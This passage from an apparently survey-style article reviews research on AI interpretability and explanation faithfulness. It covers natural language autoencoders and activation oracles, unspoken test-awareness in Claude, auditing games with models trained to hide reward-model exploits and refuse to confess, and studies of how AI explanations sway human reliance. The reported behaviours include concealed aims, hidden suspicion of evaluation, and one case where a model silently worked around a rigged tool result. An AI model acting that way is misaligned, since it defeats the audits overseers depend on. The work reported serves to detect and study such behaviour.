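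Their reply seems right, and it points to another weakness in the experiment. The added direction comes from the rebuilding model, which has learned how text about penalties corresponds to internal states. It might therefore supply a working "penalty" direction even if nothing in the original internal state corresponded to the word "rewarded". This makes a successful edit better evidence about the rebuilding model than about the original description. Removing the "rewarded" content without adding anything would be a more direct test. If Claude then lost its preference for even numbers, the description would have correctly identified something Claude was using.

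The argument is weaker against NLAs as a source of hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. In one audit, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before the tool returned its result, and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Other descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude's unprompted replies in Russian.

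Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. They would report the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and mark each explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. An easy first step is to edit the explanatory clause and rebuild the activation from the edited description. If the activation doesn't change, the score gives no support for the clause. If it does change, researchers can add the difference to the network and see whether the output changes as the clause predicts.

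### Does the model suspect a test?

An explanation is harder to check when nobody can observe what it describes. Anthropic wants to know whether a model suspects it is in a safety test when it hasn't written that it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed suspicion of a test.

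In 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, Anthropic reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so in writing. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use. Steering Claude towards internal states associated with being tested raised the rate, and steering it away from them lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

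The descriptions therefore seem to track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing benchmark formatting or an artificial prompt would behave the same way. Formatting is harder to blame for the steering result, because the prompts stayed the same. However, the researchers built the steering direction from a prompt in which they told the model it was being tested, so they may have added the topic of testing without adding any suspicion.

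The percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If a grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 22% of transcripts by mistake. The rate in ordinary use is low, so errors must be rarer there, but benchmark questions may cause more of them.

The method can also miss real suspicion. In a blackmail test, Claude more often wrote that it suspected a test than the NLA detected that suspicion, and even the NLA's descriptions at positions next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the NLA's rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, and don't treat them as estimates of how strongly Claude suspects anything.

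Researchers sample positions at random partly because each description takes hundreds of tokens to write. Torrielli and colleagues reduced the computation needed by choosing positions based on the structure of the chat. On three of their four datasets, reading 5% of positions achieved about 96% of the success rate of reading them all.

### Asking an activation a question

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use an activation oracle, a language model that takes an activation and answers a question about it. The oracle learns from activations for which researchers already know the right answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced the name.

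A question makes the oracle's output more focused, but the output can be a guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but false explanation involving memorable brand names.

Asking the original model can work as well as asking the oracle. *Activation Oracles* reports an informal check in which a model described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Follow-up questions to the model itself did about as well. This is a single example, but it shows why oracles need to be compared with ordinary questioning.

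Oracles also don't indicate how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using models that concealed a secret word. Having the oracle score each candidate on a list of possible answers gave the most accurate results and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't make that list in advance.

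*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test for whether an oracle is guessing from the words alone. The test gives the oracle activations from the same words in different earlier contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recognises the words will answer the same way each time.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a special symbol to its reply when it recognised an evaluation, while leaving the recognition out of its written reasoning. Researchers can use the symbol to check whether an interpretability method detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Neither probes nor activation oracles could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations. The symbol is a trained stand-in for recognition, but a similar test of NLAs,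 which the experiment did not include, would still be more informative than showing that their readings change in the expected direction.

### Training the network to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the network under study instead of the model that describes it. During training, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from the network's internal states, and the network learns to keep those facts easy to read:

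loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

where w sets how much readability counts. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs trained on these networks stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. About 45% of the words that the describing model attributed to the text appeared in it, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the network. A separate probe was more reliable than the descriptions. Given a true claim and a false one, it ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% on the ordinary network.

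Dingeto also tested the probe by putting false words into honest descriptions, choosing the words that harmed the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for a false claim. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, but on the ordinary network its accuracy fell to chance.

This is a good way to check particular facts if someone chooses them in advance and trains the network to keep them readable. It can't be added to a finished model without further training, and it wouldn't reveal a hidden aim that nobody had thought to include. It also doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. The probe confirms that an activation contains a fact, but the network may hardly use that fact, since swapping in a different activation barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

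## Do explanations help predict what the model will do next?

Researchers can check whether an explanation helps someone predict a network's answers, even when they can't tell whether it matches what happens inside the network. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs like this one.

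Predicting what a model will do on new inputs is a fair test of behavioural understanding, but an incomplete test of mechanistic understanding, because it doesn't require predicting what would happen if a step inside the network changed.

The result also depends on how researchers change the inputs. The imaginary lender's income rule, for example, would fail to predict the model's decisions if they changed only postcodes. A faithful explanation can fail too. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's full list of weights is perfectly faithful, yet people can hardly predict anything from it.

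### Predictions with and without an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict the outputs of models that judged film reviews or estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations. In one version of the test, they saw the model's answer to one input and predicted its answer to an altered one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, and half of the alterations changed its answer, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the right answers.

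Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped students predict the model's output, each only in some conditions. LIME raised their accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised their accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points, from 63%. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated more highly.

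One of the failures involved the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model judged positive. When three words were replaced, including "bittersweet", the model judged the review negative. One method had explained the original verdict by the presence of "bittersweet". The word may have been enough for a positive verdict, but this explanation didn't help the students predict the verdict once the word was removed.

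Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. On such yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from a model's explanations matched its real answers about 80% of the time. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly better for making these predictions than an explanation written afterwards.

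People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were barely correlated with this score (about 0.01). Disagreement among the raters can't account for that, since their ratings correlated at 0.39 with one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for predicting what the model will do.

The 80% figure has no baseline, however. Readers might have predicted many of the answers without an explanation. Later work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore compares predictions made with and without explanations, as Hase and Bansal did.

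### A more favourable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this comparison on 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

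normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. According to Mayne and colleagues, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as predictors, also had positive results.

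Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. The models' own explanations therefore contain some extra information, but another model's explanation provides about nine-tenths of the benefit.

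About 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Finding an odd behaviour and its cause

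With patients and moral dilemmas, the researchers decide beforehand what can vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause in advance. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out odd behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

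One prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, and adding a comment that explained what each parameter did still left the error rate at about 73%. The names apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the largest possible result, even though it had done the arithmetic correctly.

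Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the results in between. The false claims aren't obviously false, because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying. The labels depend only on the measured rates, so they aren't affected if the investigator is wrong about the cause.

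The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the same test. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

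| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing between two and ten tool calls, reading more or fewer positions in the text, and having another Claude model improve the instructions for each tool overnight. None of this helped. They had selected claims with clear and reproducible causes, which might have favoured the baseline, but the result was the same when they included the other claims.

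The result was again the same when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered, although the written reasoning could mislead. In one example, the model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But when the investigator moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

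### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions sometimes added useful information. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus 4.8 had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt also said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and Opus 4.8 correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference.

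In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a famous streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in that default.

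The descriptions almost never stated a cause. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. Only three (0.6%) had an NLA description that explicitly gave the edited feature as the cause. Reading the descriptions at every position in the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common, and appeared more often for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to the baseline prediction improved its score by only 0.001. Opus 4.8 could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

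### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether an auditor can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues built the model that recommended chocolate for soup, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for such a game. Its training texts described a made-up Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide this. An auditor wins by discovering the motive behind the odd behaviours.

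Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the auditor won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. The auditor had no access to the documents used to teach the model about the biases, and the NLA wasn't trained on them.

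A win rate of 12–15% is still low, and the NLA didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the individual quirks. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had worked in an earlier version of the game, but only when researchers trained them on the same data as the model, which helped the auditor trace the quirks back to the documents.

One model can't show how widely these results apply. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. With ordinary chat access, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model.

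Tools that read or changed internal states helped mainly with models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confession. With these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and tools that helped with easy models often made results worse with harder ones. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model.

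### Implanted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies mainly in where the cause can be found. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the prompt. That strategy wouldn't work for randomNum, because "max" and "min" are already in the prompt. The auditor would need to learn that these names cause the error, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. This explanation fits the results from *AuditBench*, where the benefit depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model to show the behaviour.

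How much a tool can add also depends on the baseline. In CHIVE, the baseline predictor is a very capable model that can read the whole conversation. In the game with the chocolate recipes, the motive came from training documents that the auditor couldn't see, so a tool could add much more.

The two tests also differ because an auditor has to come up with the right idea, while a CHIVE predictor has to judge an idea that someone else supplies. NLAs could be good for suggesting causes but poor for choosing between them, and their developers do recommend them as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that coming up with hypotheses is where researchers most need help. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including Claude's unprompted replies in Russian, and asked them to guess the causes.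 For each behaviour, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions left out the causes but may have contained hints, because the people who wrote them already knew the causes. If the result holds, though, judging between hypotheses, which CHIVE tests, is harder than coming up with them.

CHIVE also limits the tools to reading activations, because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and changing the activations would nearly do so. This is reasonable for a test of prediction, but it excludes interventions such as swapping Texas features for California features. The study didn't test attribution graphs either. Its result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but much weaker evidence against interpretability research that changes activations.

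The NLAs in the study were also ones for open models. The more accurate NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 might have done better.

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by making the edit and looking at the result. A complete investigation costs about $1–2 in fees for the investigating model. Karvonen and colleagues offer the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's behaviour. Failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust the tools less on questions whose answers can't be checked this way. This inference isn't certain, because a suspicion that appears nowhere in the conversation may be more like a hidden word than a misleading parameter name, and the tools have done better at finding hidden words.

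### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models. They followed one of a model's own responses with a claim that some edit to the prompt would change its behaviour, and trained the model to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such claims from Claude's investigations. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, trained on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself, so its improvement can't be due to a stronger investigator.

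Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't trained on, including edits to prompts from a different source. Their scores came within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which their training hadn't targeted.

In one of the hint tests, users gave their own opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model got better at ranking the cases but still rarely answered yes, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

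These models may have learned about their own behaviour the same way an outsider would. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign that either had used private access to its internal states. However, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models explaining themselves, and other researchers have found one in tests with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviours are so varied.

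In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write out the causes of their behaviour, rather than just answer yes or no, and to name edits that would demonstrate those causes. They gave these explanations to five other language models, which predicted the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations didn't improve the predictions. This differs from what Mayne and colleagues found, perhaps because an odd response in a long conversation is harder to explain than a decision about a few facts in a table. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific causes and edits confidently, but they were often wrong.

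## Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

A doctor or loan officer who gets advice from an AI system has to decide whether to accept it, but rarely needs to predict what the system will do next. Developers often add explanations to help with that decision. Studies of whether this works measure at least three things: how much people trust the AI or feel confident, how often they agree with it, and how often the final decision is right.

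Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers,

accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those rejected)

Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They accept 72 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, so they decide 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions. They now agree with the AI in 92 cases instead of 84 and may feel more confident, but they are no more accurate.

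### Apartments, beer reviews and logic questions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula produced the predictions, so it was a faithful explanation by design.

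People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-input model, although following it would have made them more accurate. The model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

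Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated the difference between the groups. A faithful explanation can therefore improve people's behavioural understanding while making them worse at catching mistakes.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem with earlier studies that reported better decisions with explanations, which is that the AI was more accurate than the people it assisted. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will probably raise their accuracy, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

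Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, people were right 88% of the time.

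No explanation, even one written by experts, improved people's accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did on any task. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, it raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes on their own and learned to rely on the AI less.

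### When the best kind of help depends on the task

More recent experiments use explanations written by language models. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began by testing 27 students on visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

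Two further experiments gave each student one kind of help. In one, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles each. In the other, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each. There were 20 students in every group, and the AI was always wrong on four of the ten items. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. The results include:

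| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
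| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The visual puzzles give only weak evidence that probabilities work better than explanations. The group shown explanations made 13 corrections out of 80 chances (16.2%), and the group shown probabilities made 30 out of 80 (37.5%). However, the differences among the four groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The two groups also got their answers from different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with explanations, and a specialised puzzle network supplied the answers with probabilities. The puzzle network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

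On the LSAT questions, people did best with the language model's explanations, the only kind of help that made them more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on corrected errors is less clear, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both measures and one of the two may be a mistake. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

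Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of help was consistently best. They suggest that written explanations suit questions that are themselves written arguments, but that readers have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle from words back into shapes. Probabilities may also have been less useful on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5, the model used for those questions, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The experiments used different tasks, models and explanations, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

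### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised their average rating by 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. Arguments in favour of right answers lowered their average rating by 0.26 and 0.44, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

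*From Plausible to Actionable* cites this experiment as evidence about models' explanations of their own answers. But GPT-4o wrote these arguments on request, including arguments for answers it might never have chosen. The experiment shows that a language model can make a wrong answer seem more plausible, even on common-sense questions, but not how often a model's ordinary explanations do so.

Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people agree with an AI more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People with neutral explanations followed the AI significantly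 more often than people with none, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

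| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept an answer whether or not it is right, but their figures support this only weakly. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with groups this small, and the full reasoning didn't raise it at all.

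More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they said it hadn't helped. People rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how the first model reached its answer.

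Trust questionnaires can also fail to detect a change in how carefully people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral situations, and tested it on 800 people. People often trusted flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone made them scrutinise the reasoning less but hardly changed how much trust they reported.

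### Why reading an explanation can feel like understanding

One proposed cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, because trying to explain a device exposed gaps that people hadn't noticed.

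People who read an AI's explanation rarely have to reproduce it or use it to work anything out, so they can miss similar gaps. This would fit the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. But none of the experiments above tested it directly. Researchers could test it by asking readers to reconstruct the explanation or predict a new case from it, and checking whether their confidence falls.

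Palod and colleagues suggest two other possible causes: step-by-step reasoning resembles an expert's working, and developers train models to write answers people find satisfying. The bathroom mistake seems to have had a different cause, since drawing attention to the layout removed most of the harm.

### When explanations help

Explanations seem to help most when readers can check them against the task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from an AI. The AI's answers were sometimes wrong, and some came with explanations or clickable sources. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both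 of which gave them something to check.

Sun found a similar pattern among people who used an AI to judge claims. They tended to report relying on the AI less if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used the AI's explanations. The correlation for explanations was weak (0.26), and it doesn't show whether using explanations increases reliance or reliance increases the use of explanations.

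Showing people arguments for and against an answer can also help, but mainly when they are unsure, and it can make them doubt what they already know. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64% of answers correctly when they saw both arguments, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. People who said they knew the solution judged 62% correctly with both arguments and 80% with only the answer, though there were few such cases. Palta and colleagues found a similar effect on common-sense questions, where showing both arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.65 to 0.75 and hardly changed those of wrong ones.

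Being able to check an explanation isn't always enough. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their expert explanations gave no significant benefit over the AI's stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations, and people did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's, but nobody has yet shown why.

### Persuasive is not the opposite of faithful

Most of these experiments vary whether people see an explanation or how persuasive it is, and few vary whether it is true of the model. The expert explanations, for example, are about the LSAT question, not about how the AI answered it. So these results can't show whether more faithful explanations would improve people's decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee better decisions, but they didn't compare their formula with an unfaithful one.

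*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) comes closer, because the researchers told a language model to misstate its reasoning in some explanations. People trusted these explanations less when they ranked them against others, but Palod and colleagues report that the difference disappeared when people saw each explanation by itself, as users normally do. However, the supposedly honest explanations were only the model's own descriptions of its reasoning, and the experiment measured how much trust people reported, not how accurate their decisions were.

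Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations don't settle the question either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one in which explanations that didn't match the picture made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Those explanations were wrong about the bird, so the experiment doesn't show how people are affected by explanations that are wrong about the model.

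Accuracy also doesn't measure whether explanations help people catch unfair decisions, which is one of the main reasons to want faithful ones. A loan officer who learned that the model had rejected an applicant because of their postcode could overturn the decision as unfair, even if postcodes predicted missed payments well. An experiment that scored only accuracy would count the reversal as a mistake if the applicant later failed to repay.

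*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Which advice applies depends on how the explanation is used. If an AI cites a symptom to support a diagnosis, a doctor can look for that symptom in the patient's notes, regardless of how the AI reached the diagnosis. A rejected loan applicant usually can't check the reason the lender gives, and needs it to be the actual reason for the refusal.

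### What EU law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Its preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but the preamble isn't binding, and lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains such a right.

An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

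Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, even when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

Neither law mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it. But under the court's words "actually applied", a merely plausible explanation is unlikely to be enough. A lender that blamed income when its model used only postcodes would not have described the procedure it applied. Enforcement is harder, because the law doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model, and the applicant can't run the model to find out. A lender could therefore give the income rule in good faith because it agrees with the model in 95% of cases. The court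 also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which a lender can check by running the model on the changed data.

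## Should interpretation aim at full understanding or at particular jobs?

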